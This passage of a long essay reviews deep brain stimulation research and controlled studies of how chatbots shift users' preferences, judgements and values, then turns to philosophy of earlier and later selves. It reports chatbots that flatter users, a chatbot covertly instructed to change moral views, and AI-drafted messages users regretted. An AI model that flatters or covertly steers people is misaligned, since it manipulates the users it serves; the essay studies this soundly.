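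The case is strong evidence that stimulation can change a person's ability to judge their own goals, but weaker evidence about the goals themselves. The patient preferred being able to move over thinking clearly, at least while he was bedridden. We can't tell from his choice whether he cared about the same people and plans in both states.

### Less control over the device, more over life

Most patients never face such a choice, but all of them give a clinical team some control over their brains. In *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) expected patients to want more of that control for themselves after surgery. They invited 59 consecutive Parkinson's patients, and 52 agreed. Before surgery, and again 3 and 6 months after it, the patients rated from 0 to 10 how much control they wanted over the stimulator's settings and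 how much control they had over their lives.

The patients' sense of control over their lives rose (*p* = 0.004), but their wish to control the stimulator fell (*p* < 0.001), contrary to what the researchers had expected. Patients whose sense of control rose more tended to lose more of their wish to control the stimulator. The correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31), so either change explains only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Neither change was related to how much the patients' movement improved on a standard clinical scale.

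The researchers also analysed interviews with 39 of the patients. The table gives the share who expressed each wish, and a patient could express more than one.

| Control the patient wanted over the settings | Before surgery | 3 months after | 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary control | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| No control | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

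Many patients said they trusted the team's expertise, and some were afraid of hurting themselves or breaking the device. These patients probably wanted control of the settings as a means to a better life, and lost interest in it once someone else was adjusting the settings well for them. If so, their goal of a better life did not change when they stopped wanting control.

But the patients may also have adjusted to what was available, since they could only switch the stimulator on and off. Merner and colleagues acknowledge that six months is a short time and that taking part in the study may have made patients trust the team more. Some patients also changed what they meant by control. Before surgery, several thought that being able to switch the stimulator on and off would give them no control, but by the end they thought it gave them primary control. This change in meaning, called a response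 shift, makes the size of the fall hard to interpret.

People who stop wanting to supervise an AI assistant might have equally good reasons. But these patients handed control to people they met regularly, who asked how they felt and changed the settings in response.

### The traits patients feared losing

Patients often worry before surgery that DBS will take away something they value about themselves. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, tested whether it does in a new group of Parkinson's patients. Each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, then separately rated how strongly the patient showed each one, before surgery and 6 and 12 months after it. Of the 52 pairs who began, 49 finished.

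Patients most often named traits connected with positive emotion, such as humour, optimism and friendliness. Others named mental abilities, independence, kindness, faith in God or commitment to their family.

On average, patients and partners both gave higher ratings after surgery than before. The researchers counted an individual patient's change at six months as meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation. By the patients' ratings, 23 of the 49 had a meaningful gain on at least one trait, 4 had a meaningful loss on at least one, and 22 had neither. By the partners' ratings, 21 patients had gains and 4 had losses.

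This design addresses two of the problems that Mara's case raised. The patients chose the traits before treatment, so they could not later pick ones that had survived it. The stimulator does not act on the partners' brains, so agreement between patients and partners makes it less likely that the patients were content only because the device had altered their judgement. The researchers also did not correct for the number of tests they ran, which made harm easier to detect.

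However, the study had no comparison group without surgery, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the stimulation. A change of one standard deviation also may not matter in daily life. Traits are also different from goals, so someone can remain funny, kind and hard-working but change what they are working for. Few studies of DBS have asked patients directly whether they still have the life goals they had before surgery.

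### Feeling more like oneself

Interviews with psychiatric patients address that question more directly. In *Becoming more oneself?*, de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who had DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which causes intrusive thoughts and repetitive acts that can take up most of a person's waking hours. The interviews took place between six months and seven and a half years after surgery. Thirteen people felt they had become more themselves, four felt they had not changed as a person, and one felt less herself. We can't infer from these proportions how common each experience is, because the researchers chose people with varied experiences, sometimes on a therapist's recommendation. The hospital also normally combined DBS with cognitive behavioural therapy.

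Most participants described changes in how they acted more than in what they believed or valued. Some now voiced opinions they had kept to themselves, and many returned to old interests rather than taking up new ones. A man whom the researchers call Peter said his convictions were the same, although his life had changed enormously now that compulsions no longer filled it. This is probably the best evidence from these interviews that goals can survive a large change in a person's state. But it relies on people remembering what they were like before treatment, and the treatment may have changed how they see themselves.

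Some priorities did change for another participant, Janet. Before treatment, she let unkind remarks pass because keeping a friendship mattered more to her than how the remarks made her feel. After treatment, she spoke up and accepted that she might lose the friend. She also became less interested in other people, could no longer concentrate on a magazine, and felt she had lost the creativity she used to bring to painting. She disliked some of these changes, but she still thought she was closer to who she really was and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others.

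It can also be hard to say what a patient's earlier goals were. Lea, one participant, said that her life had consisted of compulsions, and she was only now asking what she wanted to do with the rest of it. Another, Adrian, developed OCD at 13, so he had no adult self from before the illness to compare himself with. For people like them, a list of goals written just before surgery might mostly contain the goals that their illness still allowed.

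Patients and their families sometimes disagreed about the changes. Adrian lost about 95% of his compulsions by his own estimate and was delighted with his new openness. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but she found his behaviour embarrassing and felt that he was no longer the man she had married. When the team tried other settings, the compulsions immediately returned.

De Haan and colleagues also cite a study of 40 Parkinson's patients in which relatives noticed more impulsive behaviour three months after surgery but the patients did not. This may not contradict the close agreement between patients and partners in the study of valued traits, because that study asked about traits the patients had chosen. A person may judge their own sense of humour well without noticing that they have become impulsive.

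Patients did notice some unwelcome changes. One woman's sex drive rose so much that she felt as if someone else were standing next to her. She told her therapist, who found a better setting, and she felt like herself again. Her complaint helped because she could still tell that something was wrong and could report it to someone able to change the settings.

### How common is personality change?

Much of the worry about DBS goes back to three interview studies from the early 2000s, in which some Parkinson's patients said that they no longer recognised themselves or felt like themselves. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) describes the large ethical literature that followed and the backlash against it. Gilbert and colleagues, whom Pugh discusses, argue that ethicists relied on limited evidence and speculated about how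 often such changes happen and whether stimulation causes them.

This criticism has a good deal of support. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten years of writing on the ethics of brain stimulation. Of the 77 texts included, 65 were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 reported quantitative data. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) objects that one philosopher's conclusions about authenticity rest on the testimony of a single patient.

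Merner and colleagues point out in their study of valued traits that one early research team attributed patients' social difficulties to the problem of fitting back into family and working life, and not directly to a change in personality. Someone who has been ill for years may find it hard to live as a healthy person, and a partner who has cared for them may have to adjust as well. Merner and colleagues also warn that alarming stories can stigmatise people with implants and put others off an effective treatment.

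Pugh replies that changes to a person can matter morally even if the evidence for them is limited and their cause is uncertain. Gilbert and colleagues accept that the possibility of such changes is a serious ethical concern. DBS can certainly have psychiatric side effects. Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, traces reports of mental side effects back to 1995 but notes that the effects tend to be less severe in large studies from experienced centres. A 2026 case report, *Psychotic Symptoms Following Subthalamic DBS in Parkinson's Disease*, lists depression, mania, impulsivity and apathy among the known complications.

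Shaw and colleagues describe a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds, who preferred her "more normal" self after deep brain stimulation (DBS). Her family was concerned because her political and religious views had changed. Her values may have really changed, but we can't tell from one case whether the stimulation caused this or whether she had simply gained the freedom to think about such things.

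The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different patients. The study of valued traits is good evidence that a typical Parkinson's patient does not lose what they most value about themselves, but it is too small to tell us much about rare, severe changes. If DBS severely changed 1 patient in 100, a study of 49 patients would have about a 61% chance of including no such case. Assessments at fixed dates can also miss short episodes like those of Coutinho and colleagues' patient, which ended when someone changed the settings.

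Bluhm and colleagues, whose argument Pugh also reports, think the rare cases of mania raise different kinds of concern from those most patients face as they adjust to treatment. Janet had to get used to being more outspoken, but she could still think about whether she liked it. The Dutch man, when manic, had lost the judgement he needed to do the same.

### When an algorithm changes the settings

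Adaptive stimulation might spare some patients these problems, because it aims to stimulate only when the brain shows signs of symptoms, but it could also cause new ones. Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020), in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all working on adaptive devices. Concerns about automatic adjustment and programming were raised by 65%, about patients' autonomy and control by 57%, and about personality and identity by 30%. These are concerns about what could happen, not reports of what had happened to patients.

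One researcher imagined a device that monitors a patient with OCD for signs of hypomania. The patient has a wonderful weekend at a family wedding, and the device misclassifies their happiness as hypomania and adjusts the stimulation. The patient then becomes depressed or has more symptoms, and may not know why. Another researcher worried that a system tuned to the wrong outcome could cause side effects that nobody notices. With constant stimulation, a clinician usually makes the adjustment and can watch its effects, as Coutinho and colleagues did.

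Automatic adjustment also complicates consent, because the treatment keeps changing after patients agree to it, often without their knowledge. One researcher suggested that the device could alert patients before each adjustment and let them override it. That would help a patient who can judge what is happening, but the Dutch man might have overridden an adjustment that would have ended his mania.

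Richter argues that people can delegate lower-level decisions to a device without giving up their moral autonomy. Many of the patients who were happy to leave the settings to their doctors would probably agree. But it isn't always clear in advance which decisions are lower-level. In the Dutch case, the choice of setting determined whether the man was competent to make any other decision about his treatment.

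## What controlled studies show about conversational AI and its users' preferences

Researchers can randomly assign large numbers of people to different chatbots and compare what those people want afterwards, although they cannot switch off the effects of a conversation as they can a stimulator's. In these experiments, the AI also acts on people directly, with no doctor choosing the settings.

Most of the studies asked about preferences, such as whom a person would talk to about a personal problem. If the answer changes, the person's goal may have changed, so that different outcomes would now satisfy them. Or they may have the same goal but a new belief about how to achieve it, perhaps because the chatbot turned out to be a good listener. They may also have formed a habit of going back to the chatbot without having judged it better. In principle, good evidence against the chatbot would reverse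 a change of belief, and a break in routine would weaken a habit, while a changed goal could survive both. Most of the experiments did not test this, so we have to infer the kind of change from what else the participants reported.

### Five doses of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like someone seeking a relationship. Its behaviour ranged from being formal and cold to joking, simulating emotions, talking about itself and claiming to have had personal experiences.

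They controlled this with a steering vector, a direction in the numbers that a language model computes on its way to producing text:

*a*′ = *a* + λ*v*

Here *a* is the model's internal activity at one of its layers, *v* is the vector and λ is the dose. The researchers used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 on Llama 3.1, an openly available model. Each participant kept the same dose throughout. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaves like one with a dose of about 0.3.

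A representative sample of 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either their own emotional life or British policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions about a month later.

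The table compares the relationship-seeking chatbots (positive doses) with the relationship-avoiding ones (negative doses). All the ratings run from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Average difference | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not reliable | No reliable change in the difference |
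| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | No effect a month after a single conversation |

The friendly chatbots' advantage shrank because people gradually came to like them less and the cold ones more, at about the same rate. Engagement ratings and attachment were both highest at a friendliness dose of 0.5 and fell at a dose of 1.

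The vector changed the model's friendliness and also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users and flatter them. Some of the effects in the table may therefore come from flattery.

### Wanting more, liking less

Research on motivation distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue it. They usually go together, but someone can crave a cigarette they will not enjoy much. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting mainly by how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. With the friendly chatbots, liking declined over the month and this sadness increased.

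In a friendship the early excitement also fades, but people usually come to feel better understood. With the chatbots, that feeling fell by an average of 1.7 points a week. It fell faster with the friendly chatbots than with the cold ones, but stayed higher.

Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the chatbots, but this may not mean that participants grew more attached. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. In week one, "my conversations with the AI are finished this week" meant a break until Monday, whereas in week four it meant the end of daily access. Participants who were equally attached in both weeks could therefore have reported more sadness in week four. This does not explain why sadness rose faster with the friendly chatbots, but that extra rise was small, at 0.6 points a week for each unit of dose.

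Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of wanting in participants' behavior. When the study ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% chose to. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to those two studies. Within the month-long study, participants said goodbye to friendly and cold chatbots at similar rates on average.

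The researchers then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. Both rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without coming to want it more, and 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. Ratings vary when repeated, so some people probably fell into that last group by chance. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern of wanting it more while liking it less, and this rose to one in 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

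Despite this wanting, the friendly chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10) compared with the cold ones. These narrow intervals make a large average benefit or harm from friendliness unlikely, at least within a month. The friendly chatbots improved people's mood slightly more during each conversation, but the improvement shrank over the weeks.

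People who talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy (0.06 standard deviations). Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one conversation, while the policy group's was better. So the emotional conversations may have deprived people of a benefit more than they harmed them, although this again compares groups that the researchers did not form at random.

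The finding most likely to show a changed goal is participants' greater intention to seek AI companionship. A new belief that chatbots are good company could explain it, but by then people were enjoying the friendly chatbots less and felt less understood, so a habit fits somewhat better. However, participants were paid to come back every weekday, so we can infer little from their returning. They were also asked how likely they were to seek companionship, not whether they approved of wanting it, so someone who regretted wanting it could still have given a high answer.

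Such a habit may also not depend on a particular chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their views of it had begun to resemble their views of their own companion. Someone who switches products may therefore carry much of the old relationship to the new one.

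Kirk and colleagues found clearer changes in belief. People who used a friendly chatbot rated it 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend than people who used a cold one did. They were also somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious (4.9 points), an effect that did not appear after a single conversation. These beliefs can affect a person's goals without changing how the person states them. For example, someone who wants to be known by a friend may start to count evenings with a chatbot towards that goal.

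The chatbot's memory made little difference to most results. This is mildly reassuring about products that remember their users, but the memory was just summaries of past conversations. The experiment did not test a full closed-loop system, which could adjust its friendliness to keep a particular person coming back.

### Choosing a human or an AI listener

The experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* show beliefs about means more clearly. In two of them, participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so only some participants got the kind they had chosen. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI (ChatGPT in one experiment, Claude in the other) and the human listeners received the same instructions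 to be supportive.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whom they would choose the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared both among people who had originally wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human.

About 68% of the participants who talked to an AI for five minutes had already chosen an AI beforehand, and their overall preference barely changed. Among those who talked to a human, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore seems to come from people who found that talking to a stranger was better than they had feared, rather than from people won over by the AI. The comparison is rough because the first question was about an experience participants had just recalled and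 the second was about a future one.

Their ratings support this. After talking to a human, people rated human listeners as less judgemental than they had expected, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. People who talked to an AI raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.1 points. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI ended up rating AI support as highly as those who had wanted an AI from the start. Whether they talked to a human or an AI, participants revised their beliefs about that kind of listener and changed their choice accordingly. They could have done so without any change in what they wanted from the conversation.

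The new beliefs may be accurate about five-minute chats with strangers but a poor guide to choosing between an AI and a friend. Only people who had chosen to talk to an AI clearly preferred the AI conversations to human ones, even though an automated rating found no difference in empathy between the AI's messages to them and its messages to people who had not chosen it.

The same research included the 28-day study mentioned earlier, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people had daily conversations with an AI. When asked whom they would talk to about personal issues, 25.4% named an AI at the start and 31.9% at the end, while the share who named a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People could give more than one answer.

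Every participant used ChatGPT, so the overall change could have had other causes, such as a shift in public attitudes during the same month or people simply answering differently the second time. But those causes should have affected everyone, and the shift towards AI did not appear among people randomly assigned to non-personal topics. This is good evidence that personal conversations with an AI make people more willing to have them again.

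This result does not show how people would have developed without AI. It also comes from unusually persistent users, since the researchers kept only those of the 2,539 people enrolled who met strict rules about daily use. The researchers asked participants about their preferences but did not record whom they later confided in.

Participants whose ChatGPT conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to name an AI at the end. Validation may change preferences, or people who were already opening up to the AI may have prompted it to validate them more.

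### Expecting more of other people

An AI can also change a goal by raising a person's standards. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,364 American adults. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI 12 times over three weeks, and a fourth group had no AI.

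By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

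The researchers think the AI raised participants' standard for being understood. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Participants who saw little difference between people and the AI tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. If the researchers' explanation is right, participants still wanted to be understood but needed more to be satisfied, which is a change in the goal itself and not only in the means. Their satisfaction ratings would then contain a response shift.

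Another possible explanation is that their relationships got worse. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused and less considerate advice than the others, and people who followed it may have had more difficult conversations with their friends.

The effects were small. The researchers had chosen dilemmas in which the participant was considering something unwise, so that agreement could do harm. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so we can't compare it with the AI groups on the weekly questions about satisfaction and advice. Sycophantic AI left people less satisfied than neutral AI did, but we don't know whether they would have been more satisfied with no AI.

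In a shorter experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of one conversation. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough. As a result, they may talk to friends less even if their goals have not changed, because a person who got what they wanted from one conversation has less reason to start another.

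When the researchers let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Changed judgements

People with settled goals can still act differently if an AI changes how they see a situation. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 participants. AI systems tend to exaggerate biases in human judgement, and people who use the systems then take on the exaggerated bias, so a small error can grow with repeated interaction. In the experiments, this amplification was significantly greater than when people interacted with other people.

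Participants often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them. According to The Debrief, a news site, they were less easily influenced when the researchers told them the judgements came from another person, which suggests they expected an AI to be more accurate. Accurate AI systems improved people's judgement.

These results are about beliefs and perception, which matter for goals because people act on what they perceive. Someone who starts to misread their friends' faces as bored may stop inviting them round, and a record of their behaviour would look like a loss of interest in friendship. They might start inviting their friends again if the misperception were corrected.

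Moral judgements are closer to what people value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds, and another four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects.

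The first chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. On average, the arguments for leniency lowered ratings from 7.5 to 7.0, and those for strictness raised them from 3.2 to 4.4. The 47 people who came back two weeks later had not returned to their original views. Ratings for the other four cases stayed about the same throughout.

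The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants did not notice the persuasion. That is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like them.

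The results don't fully support the title's claim about moral values. A participant could care about fairness as much as before but have heard a reason to think that this manager's act was less unfair than it looked. Opinions about how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed only slightly and inconsistently, though they might also have shifted if deeper values had. The study does show that a few minutes of deliberate persuasion can change people's moral judgments for at least two weeks, but ordinary assistants do not usually have instructions to persuade people in this way.

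### Regret in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is an observational study, without a control group, of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated how far each remaining conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. On a four-step scale, its ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

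Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, which they call *actualised* distortion. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached them on. Many of them soon regretted it, and the study's summary includes phrases such as "it wasn't me".

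These people had acted against their values, but their regret suggests that they still held those values and judged the message by them. The woman whose sex drive rose during brain stimulation was in a similar position.

The study found no actualised distortion of value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A person whose values an AI had really changed would probably not regret the change or report it. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not track how a person's values changed over months. The result may not hold for other samples either. The classifier evidently flagged some cases in a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, since the study reports ratings for actualised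 value distortion there.

Those ratings also show that users' approval is weak evidence that a conversation served them well. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They did so less often than usual when they had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed by then.

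### Beyond a month

The most informative experiments on preferences lasted four weeks or less. Trials of mental health chatbots sometimes run longer, but they measure symptoms. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less.

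To follow users for longer, we have to rely on studies without random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

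People who used the service more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it a year later. Using it mainly for companionship, or confiding in it a lot, did not predict continued use. This is roughly what we would expect if habit kept people coming back more than attachment did, but the researchers did not measure habit directly, and heavy users may have liked the service more.

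People who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey also spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. The associations are small. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so people could equally have turned to chatbots after their social lives had shrunk. The findings do not contradict those of Kirk and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues followed people who had sought out AI characters themselves, while Kirk and colleagues gave friendly chatbots to a cross-section of the public for a month.

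The surveys did not measure what these users wanted from their social lives. Someone who had lost interest in making friends and someone who was still trying and failing could have given the same answers about their chatbot and the time they spent with other people. If their answers differed at all, it would be on wellbeing, where the person who had lost interest might well score higher.

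## Whose judgement counts: the person before the change or the person after it

Even with a complete record of what Mara wanted in January and what she wants in June, we would have to choose her *reference goals*, the goals we judge her assistant against. They could be her earlier goals, her later goals, a weighted combination of the two, or whichever goals she reached by an acceptable process. Philosophers have defended versions of all four answers, mostly with examples about promises, illness and parenthood.

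### The person before the change

The argument for Mara's earlier goals is that she chose them before the assistant could influence her, and that people are entitled to decide in advance how others should treat them. If both are true, we should judge the assistant by her January list even if she no longer cares about it.

In the best-known test of advance decisions, from *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century, a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age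 he does lose them, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

Parfit compares this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes. The friend can ignore your begging because addiction impairs your judgement. But the nobleman's judgement isn't impaired, and most people think someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to him. So his wife is still bound only if the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit thinks she could reasonably see it that way. He argues that if personal identity consists in connections of memory, character and intention, it comes in degrees, and after a large enough change we can speak of an earlier and a later self.

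This defence of the earlier self has a problem. If the middle-aged man is a different self, it is unclear why the young man may give away the older man's land. Parfit notes that you can promise to help all of someone's later selves, but you can plausibly bind only your own present self. The same problem arises for Mara. If Mara in June is a different self from Mara in January, the January list is one person's plan for another person's evenings. If she is the same self, she can release the assistant from it.

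Binding yourself in advance is easier to defend when the change is temporary. Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) gives the example of someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media at 1pm. He would rather not log on at all than stay for half an hour, but he knows that once he logs on, he will want the half hour. By 1:31 he will wish he had stopped after five minutes. An app that logs him off at 1:05 goes against what he wants at that moment, but it matches what he wants both before and after.

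Psychiatric self-binding directives have the same structure. A person with bipolar disorder writes, while well, that doctors should admit or treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel et al., 2021) reports a survey of people in the United Kingdom with the condition. Of the 565 who explained their views in writing, 82% endorsed such directives, mostly because they knew that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Another 12% rejected them, some because of practical worries and others because they thought that their judgement during an episode was still valid or that forced treatment would violate their rights.

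This is good evidence that many patients want to be able to bind themselves, but weaker evidence that the directives should override a refusal, because people who are well may not speak for themselves as they are in an episode. However, many of these patients have been through several episodes and recovered, so they know both states. Mara, by contrast, had not yet spent six months with the assistant when she wrote her list, and she may never go through a recovery that leads her to agree with the list again.

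The person's earlier goals were free of the assistant's influence, but not of other influences. Long illness, for example, may have narrowed the goals of some brain stimulation patients before surgery. Kanwal and Tran accept that what would happen without intervention is a poor standard when a person's existing path reflects discrimination, addiction or violence.

A defender of the earlier goals can reply that evidence about the assistant only has to be independent of the assistant. Mara may have written her list in a bad mood, but the assistant did not write it. I think this reply succeeds, but it supports using the list as evidence about the assistant, not letting it decide how Mara should live.

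If her January goals did have that authority, she could never properly change her mind. Pettigrew raises this objection to *resolute choice*, the theory that people should pick the plan they now like best and then follow it exactly. Once someone had a plan for their whole life, acting on any new preference would be irrational. An assistant that enforced such a plan would cause *lock-in*, in which goals from one time become so entrenched that the person can no longer revise them.

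### When the earlier person never comes back

Dementia is a harder case than bipolar disorder because the person who wrote the directive will not recover to confirm it. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her found that she enjoyed simple things, such as painting and listening to music, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin asks us to suppose that Margo, when well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Should her doctors treat her if she now catches pneumonia?

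Dworkin thinks they have a strong reason not to. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a meal, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He thinks critical interests matter more, and that people keep them even when they can no longer think about them. Only the earlier Margo could judge her life as a whole, so her judgement should decide.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disputes this in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argues that people who sign directives often know little about what life with dementia will be like, and that many do not live by an overall plan that a happy but confused old age would spoil. She adds that the Margo who would die if the directive were followed has an interest in living but none in the plan.

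Margo would lose a life she enjoys if she went untreated, and that seems to me enough to favour treating her, at least while she is content. A defender of Dworkin could reply that we respect people's wills even though the dead no longer care about their property, but carrying out a will takes nothing from the person who wrote it. This argument for treating Margo would not justify ignoring the rest of her directive, such as her choice of who should look after her.

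Even if Dworkin is right, his argument doesn't support giving Mara's January list authority. He gives the earlier Margo authority because the later Margo can no longer judge her life as a whole, not because the earlier one came first. Mara can still judge her own life as a whole in June.

The argument does apply to the Dutch patient who was competent only when his stimulator was off. If the earlier judgement has authority, his doctors were right to act on his choice to be able to move, even though it meant living with mania. But as Glannon pointed out, they could ask him again, so they had less reason than Margo's doctors to treat one decision as final.

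### The person after the change

Only Mara in June knows what her new life is like, and she is the one who has to live it. That is the argument for judging by her later goals, but neither fact shows that her approval settles whether the assistant served her well.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is the main source for the idea that some experiences teach a person something they could not have learned any other way. Some of these experiences also change the person's core values. Becoming a parent can do both. One of Paul's examples is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it and you can't understand until you try it, but you can't tell whether being a vampire is good or only makes people think it is.

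In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes spending more than ten years deciding whether to adopt a child. He valued time with friends more than life as a parent, but he had seen other people's priorities reverse when they had children. He could not decide by asking which values he would rather have, because that preference might change too. Paul suggests that people can sometimes choose by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like. This requires a choice, and Mara was never asked whether she wanted to discover what needing her friends less was like.

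Relying on the later person's knowledge is a problem because the experience that supplies it may also change the person's standards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, examines a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for *nudges*, which steer people's choices without removing any options. The test accepts a nudge if people judge afterwards, with time to reflect and the relevant evidence, that it left them better off. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out a problem. Suppose a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant man into adopting a child. He comes to love the child and is glad when he learns what the government did. The government's actions pass the test, although they clearly wronged him.

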